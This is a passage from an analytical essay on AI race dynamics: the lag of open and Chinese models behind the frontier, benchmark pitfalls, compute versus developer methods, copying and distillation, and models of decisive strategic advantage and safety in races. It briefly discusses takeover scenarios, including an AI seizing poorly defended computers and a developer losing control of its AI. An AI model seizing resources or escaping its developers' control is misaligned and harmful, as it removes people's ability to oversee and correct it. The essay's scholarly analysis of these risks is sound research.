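Stanford HAI also expresses the rating differences as percentages. The best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and 3.3 per cent in March 2026. These figures show the direction of change, but their size means little because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but reduce the 3.3 per cent lead to 2 per cent. The best closed model's predicted share of votes against the best open one rose from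 51 to 57 per cent.

### What can mislead

The apparent lag depends heavily on which tests we use. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Moonshot's selection included no tests of long documents or cybersecurity and little serious mathematics. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index that gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

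Public tests seem to understate how far open models lag. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions anyone can read, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers of open models may train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, or put more effort into the kinds of task that public tests contain. Part of the difference could also arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. The lag had grown since early 2025 on both kinds of test, which agrees with the votes on Arena and the small increase in Epoch AI's figures.

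Saturated tests, on which the best models get nearly everything right, make competitors look closer than they are. A model that scores 95 per cent makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 90 per cent, although only 5 points separate them. Faulty questions make this worse, and Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2 to 42 per cent. Companies can also improve their Arena ratings by training on votes from the site, so close ratings there may partly reflect skill at pleasing its users.

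Public scores also exclude unreleased models. Kaplan's charts show three from Anthropic, dated August, September and November 2026. The last scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, so we can't correct the published lag simply by adding a few months.

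Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower needs to catch up can be quite different. Suppose both companies' best models score 100 and the leader then releases one that scores 110. A day after the release, the lag measured this way is one day, because the leader's best model scored 100 until the release. But if the follower gains one point a month, it needs ten months to reach 110.

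scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's backward-looking lag at about five months. It also extended the trends of individual Chinese companies, which suggested that one of them would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between 6.6 and 12.5 months after its April 2026 release. This forecast assumes that the trends continue, and scaling01 had to estimate Mythos Preview's score because Epoch AI had not published one.

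### Compute or "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of each model's performance came from the computing power used to train it, progress shared by all developers, its developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and features of the individual model.

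They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted the scores for guessing. Because gains near 100 per cent are harder to achieve, they converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They then fitted the equation

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

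Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. This would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, but a score of 90 per cent only to 95 per cent. The other effects can also be expressed as multiples of compute. Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 60.

Across all the models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance. Developer effects explained 14 to 18 per cent, depending on whether the sample included small developers, and shared progress explained much less. Nearly half the variation was specific to individual models. Some of a developer's models could be 41 times as compute-efficient as others, even after allowing for release dates. Developers evidently have trouble repeating their own best results, which is consistent with Rivkin's argument that complex designs are hard to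 copy.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first year of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last period, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
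| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier, and they found similar results on a mathematics test.

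Below the frontier, better methods made a large difference. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start. Followers can therefore reach an old level of performance with much less compute, even if the newest level still requires a lot.

These results probably exaggerate the importance of compute at the frontier, because they start from Llama 2, which was not the best model in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, 26 times as many as Llama 2. Compute grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2. With the same equation, the smaller growth adds 1.8 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, but that is still more than twice what shared progress adds.

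OpenAI does not disclose how much compute it uses, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for 16 models. When they left these models out, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed about twice as much as shared progress to the improvement at the frontier, instead of four times as much.

The developer effects are least certain for the companies closest to the frontier. OpenAI's effect is estimated at 0.805, with a standard error of 0.692. If we take the value of compute as known, the 95 per cent range for OpenAI's efficiency runs from 0.2 to about 550 times that of a small developer. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are almost as imprecise. The study is good evidence that some developers use compute better than others, but it can't show whether OpenAI's methods are better than Anthropic's.

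A developer's "secret sauce" in these figures may also include what it gained by distilling a rival's models, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of stronger "teacher" models as part of a developer's own technology. Microsoft, for example, has one of the largest developer effects, and it trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models generated.

### Does algorithmic progress matter more?

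Kaplan seems to contradict the study. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at most about a fortieth of the estimate Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5.

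The two accounts largely cover different periods and kinds of model. The study ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data did not cover the compute they used while answering. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. Much of the later progress has come from reinforcement learning, as the Sonnet scores suggest. Compute could therefore have driven most of the progress up to early 2025, and better methods could have driven most of it since then.

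The accounts conflict over how reliable the public estimates are. Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were also too high, by a factor of ten, compute's contribution to the improvement since Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the other factors' contribution would rise by the same amount. Kaplan knows Anthropic's true figures, but outsiders can't check them, and he made the claim while arguing that compute is a poor measure for deciding when to slow development.

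A company with little compute would be at a disadvantage under either account, because it could complete only a small final training run or only a few experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers find better methods by running experiments.

Better methods might explain how followers with far less compute stay within months of the leaders. An older estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in 7 to 10 months, compared with just over two years at the older rate.

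The shorter times agree well with the measured lag of Chinese developers, but the two partly reflect the same thing, because MIRI calculated its rates from models that had caught up. The rates also depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute inefficiently, so almost any later model of similar ability makes progress look fast.

### Is copying the reason?

Mertens and colleagues did not measure copying. Their "shared progress" is whatever improved everybody's models over time, including methods that developers copied, found independently or read about in the same paper. All developer effects would be zero if every company copied its rivals immediately, but also if no company copied anything and all had equally good researchers. The remaining differences suggest that copying is incomplete, but they don't show how much of it there is.

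Several other explanations could account for a close race, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | What we would expect | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Followers gain the leader's new skills soon after it does, without matching its spending | DeepSeek's R1 fits, but some methods seem to have spread slowly |
| Common suppliers | Companies with the same chips improve together, and those without them fall behind | Partly, since Chinese companies are behind but not far behind |
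| Similar budgets | Companies that spend alike perform alike | Well for OpenAI and Anthropic, but badly for DeepSeek |
| Diminishing returns | The leader slows down and the rest catch up | Well on saturated tests, but badly on the ECI |
| More competitors | The leader's margin over the runner-up shrinks, but not its margin over the average | Fits the ratings on Arena |

Diminishing returns are the least convincing explanation for why the leading developers are close in general capability. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. If the leaders had nearly reached a limit, their progress would have slowed.

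The gap at the top could have narrowed partly because there are more competitors, without any change in what companies learned from each other. In the small model, adding firms shrank the leader's margin over the runner-up even though copying was no stronger. OpenAI had few serious rivals in early 2023 and now has many.

Some evidence suggests that an important method spread slowly even between leading companies. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of notes, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Others have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

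If so, a rich and capable rival took about a year to get the full benefit of a method that OpenAI had publicly outlined. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview, but a first working copy doesn't necessarily bring the full benefit. The data for individual companies are sparse, so the dates could be off by some months.

Anthropic evidently believes it still has methods worth copying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if its rivals already knew its methods.

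Copying probably does more to explain why Chinese and open-weight developers are only months behind than why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so close together. The American leaders have similar budgets and suppliers, which could keep them level even if they learned little from each other. Equal spending can't explain the position of developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute, so they must be making better use of what they have, through published methods, distillation, their own research or a combination of these.

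Better data could separate these explanations. If developers disclosed their training compute, researchers could check whether companies with similar budgets perform alike. The dates when each company adopted a method would show whether rivals copied one another or developed it independently. Researchers could compare pretraining directly if they measured each model's loss on the same fresh, private texts, per character instead of per token.

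Changes in access to the leaders' models offer another test. If distillation has been important and Anthropic's new defences work as well as early evidence suggests, the followers should fall further behind in 2027, particularly in the skills they had been extracting from Claude. The test would have to account for the possibility that followers distil other leaders' models instead, and for any change in the supply of chips to China over the same months.

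## Would a leader pull away once AI does the research?

AI developers now use their own models for much of their research. If this speeds up progress, followers will have to catch up faster to stay as close as before.

### What a month of lag is worth

Suppose capability doubles every D months and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. In those L months the leader's capability doubles L/D times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

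| Doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 times | 40 days |
| 1 month | 16 times | 10 days |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times | 2 days |

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson assumed that a first mover's head start is a fixed fraction f of the doubling time, so L = fD. The advantage is then a factor of 2^f, however long the doubling time is. A head start of a third of a doubling time gives a factor of 1.26, and a tenth gives 1.07.

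Hanson also expected the economy to double every week to month after the next transition. If AI capability doubled monthly, a follower that now trails by four months would have to cut its lag to ten days to keep its relative position. The firms Mansfield surveyed generally took more than a year just to hear of a rival's plans. Whether a leader would pull away therefore depends largely on whether leaks speed up along with progress.

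Applying the formula requires a measure of capability that can double, such as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. METR estimated in 2025 that this length was doubling about every seven months, and Epoch AI reports that growth in this length sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. If the doubling time fell from seven months to five, a model four months ahead of its rival went from handling tasks 1.49 times as long to 1.74 times as long. The formula shows how this advantage grows, but it doesn't measure what the leader could do with it, because a model that can handle tasks 1.74 times as long is not necessarily 1.74 times as useful, let alone as powerful.

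### Why leaks might not keep up

Yudkowsky focused mostly on compounding advantage and recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought they explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. A toolmaker normally sells its improvements and buys other people's, whereas an AI that improves its own software can use the improvement immediately without trading or sharing it. In an exchange that he and Hanson later reprinted, he added that competitors are less likely to share information if they are racing for a single great prize. He also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

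Recursive self-improvement does not by itself lengthen a follower's lag. A follower that takes the same path as the leader stays L months behind, however fast progress becomes. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also assumes that the follower can't take shortcuts. This is why the reader's objection to Hanson, about code kept on a private server, matters so much. Distillation has since weakened that objection, but only for models that outsiders can use.

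In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. His answer depended on how the lag between projects compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For periods in between, either outcome is possible.

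To judge how large a lead might be, Bostrom listed the dates when different countries acquired strategic technologies. The table shows the first two countries in four of the races he listed, along with two earlier naval races.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going ironclad warship (launch) | France, November 1859 | Britain, December 1860 | 13 months |
| All-big-gun battleship (launch) | Britain, February 1906 | Germany, March 1908 | 25 months |
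| Atomic bomb (test) | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb (test) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a design like the American one until November 1955, so by that measure the lag was three years. The first American in space did not reach orbit, so that lag is also longer if catching up means orbiting the Earth.

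The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months. If capability doubles yearly, a lead that long gives a 17-fold advantage, about the same as a four-month lead when capability doubles monthly. The United States did not use its bombs to stop the Soviet project, so a country with a large lead may have the means to dominate and still not do so.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

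Bostrom's argument was strongest for a very sudden change. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might dominate even if the change took years. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo judged that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive at several points in the past 300 years. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough. He considered leads of that length fairly common and put the chance of a decisive lead at over 30 per cent.

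Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times faster, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial methods at home, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

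His historical cases support the argument less than they first appear to. He points out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, which shows how much a 10-year lead would have been worth, but no country had such a lead. France launched an ironclad, and 13 months later Britain launched a larger and faster one. If the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would also have lost its foreign suppliers, including any whose products did not yet exist.

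His closing scenario also contains an arithmetic error. A one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### The two cars

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

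Suppose a leader knows 130 ideas, its rival knows 100, and each gains 10 a month. The rival is three months behind. Progress then becomes ten times faster, and each gains 100 ideas a month, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own. The leader is still 30 ideas ahead, but its rival now gains 30 ideas in nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need a lead of 300 ideas.

Kokotajlo compares two companies that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Public ideas are like a strong wind pushing both cars, which shortens the gap in time.

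Lags shrink roughly in proportion to the doubling time when most progress is public, as Hanson assumed, but they stay the same when most of it is private, so each month becomes more valuable. The public share of AI progress has probably fallen since Kokotajlo wrote, because leading developers now publish less. Kokotajlo thought that a single company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

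A reader of the review replied that leaking and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make domination more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but did not know whether it would outweigh the effect of public ideas. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far ahead of others but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to defeat a government in war if it could gain control through lobbying and persuasion.

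### How followers might keep up

In a 2014 blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", Hanson responded to Bostrom's book. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people, but he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks while the rest of the world was improving its own machines.

Christiano made a similar argument in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Slightly weaker AI would therefore have changed the world before anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful system. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* tentatively reconstructs his view that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's and could fight back.

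How well rivals could fight back depends on how far behind they are and how quickly the leader's capability doubles. If rivals could simply add their capabilities together, two that were each four months behind would match a leader whose capability doubles every four months. If the leader's capability doubled every month, it would take 16 such rivals to match it, which is more than the number of companies near the frontier today.

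Followers can also use AI to imitate faster. Suppose a follower needs one month to find out what the leader has done, two to reproduce it in small experiments and three to train a large model. If AI agents make the first two stages ten times faster, the lag falls from six months to 3.3. But if the leader's doubling time also falls, from twelve months to three, its advantage grows from a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, because the training run still takes three months.

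Long training runs limit the leader as well. It cannot double its capability every month if each doubling takes a three-month run. To pull away that fast, it would need large improvements that require little new training, or enough computing power to finish a run much sooner than its rivals.

Whether a leader pulls away also depends on how much it needs other companies. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design and chip production respectively. A company could run the software loop by itself on chips it already has. The other two involve chip designers, factories and equipment makers, who would share the gains and could supply rivals. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect power to become most concentrated if most of the progress comes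 from the software loop.

Even the software loop needs chips, and some of the leaders rent theirs from rivals. After the initial period of their agreement, for example, SpaceXAI can take back the computers it rents to Anthropic by giving 90 days' notice. That would be a strong check on a leader whose capability doubles once a year, but if capability doubled every month, Anthropic could become eight times as capable before the notice expired.

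### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, contains the most detailed data on how a leading company uses AI in its research. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices.

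In its November follow-up report, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day and estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Performance was very uneven, with agents succeeding at monitoring training runs but failing 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

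None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. A four-month lead would then grow from a 1.26-fold advantage in capability to a 1.59-fold one, assuming capability had been doubling yearly and the lag stayed at four months. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become the tasks that are hardest to automate, and possibly compute. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute than the year before.

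The size of OpenAI's lead depends more on how its speed compares with its competitors' than on the speed itself, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's data include no such comparison. If agents help OpenAI and its rivals equally, the rivals stay the same length of time behind. OpenAI would pull away in time as well as capability only if it had better agents or more compute to run them.

Opinions differ on how much agents can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on such tests with data from inside the companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasts implied that agents could handle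 tasks 33 times as long as those they managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Real research tasks are messier than test questions, so Naam's comparison is probably the better guide to how much agents help at present.

There is some evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) analyzed a chart from METR's assessment of the company and found that the data fit a jump in capability when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The faster progress might come from using Mythos for research, but the chart has only a few points, and dprkay would expect a longer delay before a new model affected its successors.

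We can also roughly check Hanson's assumption that followers' lags shrink in proportion as progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If the assumption held, lags would now be little more than half as long. Instead, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, because the earlier average includes both slow and fast periods and export controls may have held back Chinese developers. It also doesn't show how automated research affects lags, because progress sped up well before OpenAI's researchers relied on agents.

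### Models that only their developers can use

A company can use its best model for months before anyone else can. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He also said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that access to Astra explained a jump in OpenAI researchers' AI use in late July. Sottiaux was promoting his own company's product, and his plans concerned product launches, so the gain in research could be much smaller.

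Suppose the leader waits four months before releasing its model, and a follower that relies on distillation needs three months after the release to catch up.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if it releases immediately | Leader's advantage if it waits four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to wait longer before releasing their models. Before a release, a company must build safeguards, design products and train the model for uses such as making slides, all of which take effort away from improving the next model. Its leaders may not bother with a release if they think the first company to reach superintelligence will earn far more than today's products do. Safety worries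 could also hold back releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report from November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely.

The need for revenue, however, makes it harder for a leader to keep its innovations to itself. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could do so for years because investors would support it, as Google's parent did when DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. Anthropic now spends almost ten times that on compute in a single quarter. A company spending that much needs customers, although it might satisfy them with older models and keep the newest for itself.

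Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much early internal use of new models speeds up AI progress. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a rule Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would make companies wait before using a new model to help develop stronger ones. The group estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

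If this is right, a company that waited while its rival did not would lose about two weeks at first and four weeks later. These are short delays, but four weeks could matter a lot at the speeds the model predicts. Both figures are medians from forecasts with very wide ranges, and they assume AI will soon automate research completely.

Outsiders can't yet measure how much of a lead internal use creates, because the published lags leave out unreleased models.

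## Is a close race better than a lopsided one?

Hanson recommended a narrow gap to anyone who feared that a single competitor would dominate the next big innovation. If nobody can dominate, people have less need to know in advance whether the winner will treat them well. But a narrow gap may have drawbacks. Firms that expect rivals to copy them may do less research, and competitors that are nearly level may take more risks to win.

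### One winner or several

A dominant winner could be a problem even if it meant well. People can normally refuse a bad deal from one company because another will offer a better one. If one company could outproduce or overpower all the others, people would lose that protection, and nobody else could easily correct the company's mistakes. Even if its founders had good intentions, whoever controlled it after them might not. Several nearly equal companies can limit one another even if none of them is especially trustworthy.

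Yudkowsky had objected that a dominant AI might still have good goals. Hanson later separated the question of how the winners of a race treat the losers from the question of whether an AI obeys its makers. He thought developers had good reasons to keep control of their AI, but he conceded that the developer of a very destructive AI might get a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from failure.

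A narrow gap helps with the first question. Its effect on the second depends on whether the other developers can contain one developer's failure. Suppose each of three developers has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the others. If one is so far ahead that only its AI matters, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If all three are level and any failure is disastrous, the chance is 49 per cent. If the other two can contain a single failure, so that a disaster takes at least two, the chance is 10 per cent. Copying makes that last figure too optimistic, because developers that use the same methods may fail in the same way.

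### Does copying discourage research?

A firm that can't stop rivals from using its results has less reason to pay for research. But the economist Michael Spence pointed out in 1984 that leaks also make research cheaper for the industry as a whole, because several firms benefit from what one of them spends.

In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin built a model of two identical firms that includes both effects. Each firm's research lowers its own unit cost and, through leaks, lowers the other firm's by a fixed share of that amount. The firms then compete for customers. The table applies their formulas to an example in which research that cuts a firm's unit cost by x costs x². The price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, and the most any buyer would pay is 100 above the original unit cost.

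| Share of research that leaks | Cost reduction from each firm's own research | Total cost reduction per firm | Total if the firms set research jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| Half | 22.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All | 14.3 | 28.6 | 80.0 |

When everything leaks, each firm's own research lowers its costs by half as much as when nothing leaks, and the firm spends a quarter as much on it. Its costs still fall by the same total amount, because it also gets the other firm's results. Costs fall most when half the research leaks. In the last column, the firms agree on how much research to do but still compete for customers. They do more research under this agreement when leaks are large, because each takes the benefit to the other into account, and less when leaks are small, because one firm's research then mainly harms the other.

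The amounts depend on the numbers in the example, and the firms are identical, so there is no gap to narrow. But the model shows that leaks can discourage research without slowing progress.

In a 2013 study of American companies, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured how one firm's research affects other firms. It can help firms that work on similar technologies, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products. To separate the two effects, they used patents to identify firms with similar technologies, and sales data to identify firms in the same markets. They found both effects, but the shared knowledge was worth more than the lost business. They estimated that research returned 55 per cent to society and 21 per cent to the firm that paid for it.

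This is good evidence that other firms benefit greatly from leaks. It doesn't show that more copying would be better, because the study estimated the value of the research firms did, not of the research they didn't do for fear of being copied.

Copying has not obviously left AI research short of money. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to its suppliers even though followers have generally matched leading models within a year. Investors may think a lead of a few months is worth that much, or that future leads will last longer. If the technology is dangerous, somewhat slower progress might even be welcome, so the effect on safety may matter more than the effect on speed.

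### Rivals who know they are level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

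If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. The runner-up could win only by choosing a level below 0.1, which would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.2, which would be worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get from losing.

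A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and one that is 0.4 ahead accepts 20 per cent. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead takes no risk. This is the clearest argument for a lopsided race, because only a leader with a large lead can be careful without risking defeat.

The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

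| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the race can be most dangerous when everyone knows everyone's position. Halving the enmity lowers the three figures for two teams to 0, 19 and 23 per cent. But public knowledge can also be safer. When two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

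Mutual dependence can offset the danger of a narrow gap. A company that supplies its rival or owns part of it loses less when the rival wins, which amounts to lower enmity. If a deal halves both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety level stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

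In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

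In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when the decisiveness parameter m was above 6, and safer when m was lower. If the better performer always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings whether knowledge is public or private, so public knowledge does almost no extra harm even in a perfectly decisive race.

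States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. When luck plays a large part, close rivals mostly stop cutting corners because it gains them little. If capabilities are private, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is too far ahead to catch, so it may keep taking risks in a race it has almost no chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology extends an existing one, because developers then know how their efforts will translate into progress. AI development may fit this case as long as companies mostly enlarge models that already work. It fits less well if an unexpected discovery can still change who is ahead.

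The historical cases illustrate the theory but can't test it, because there is only one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy encouraged a race in this case, but the race came from the mistaken estimate as much as from the gap itself.

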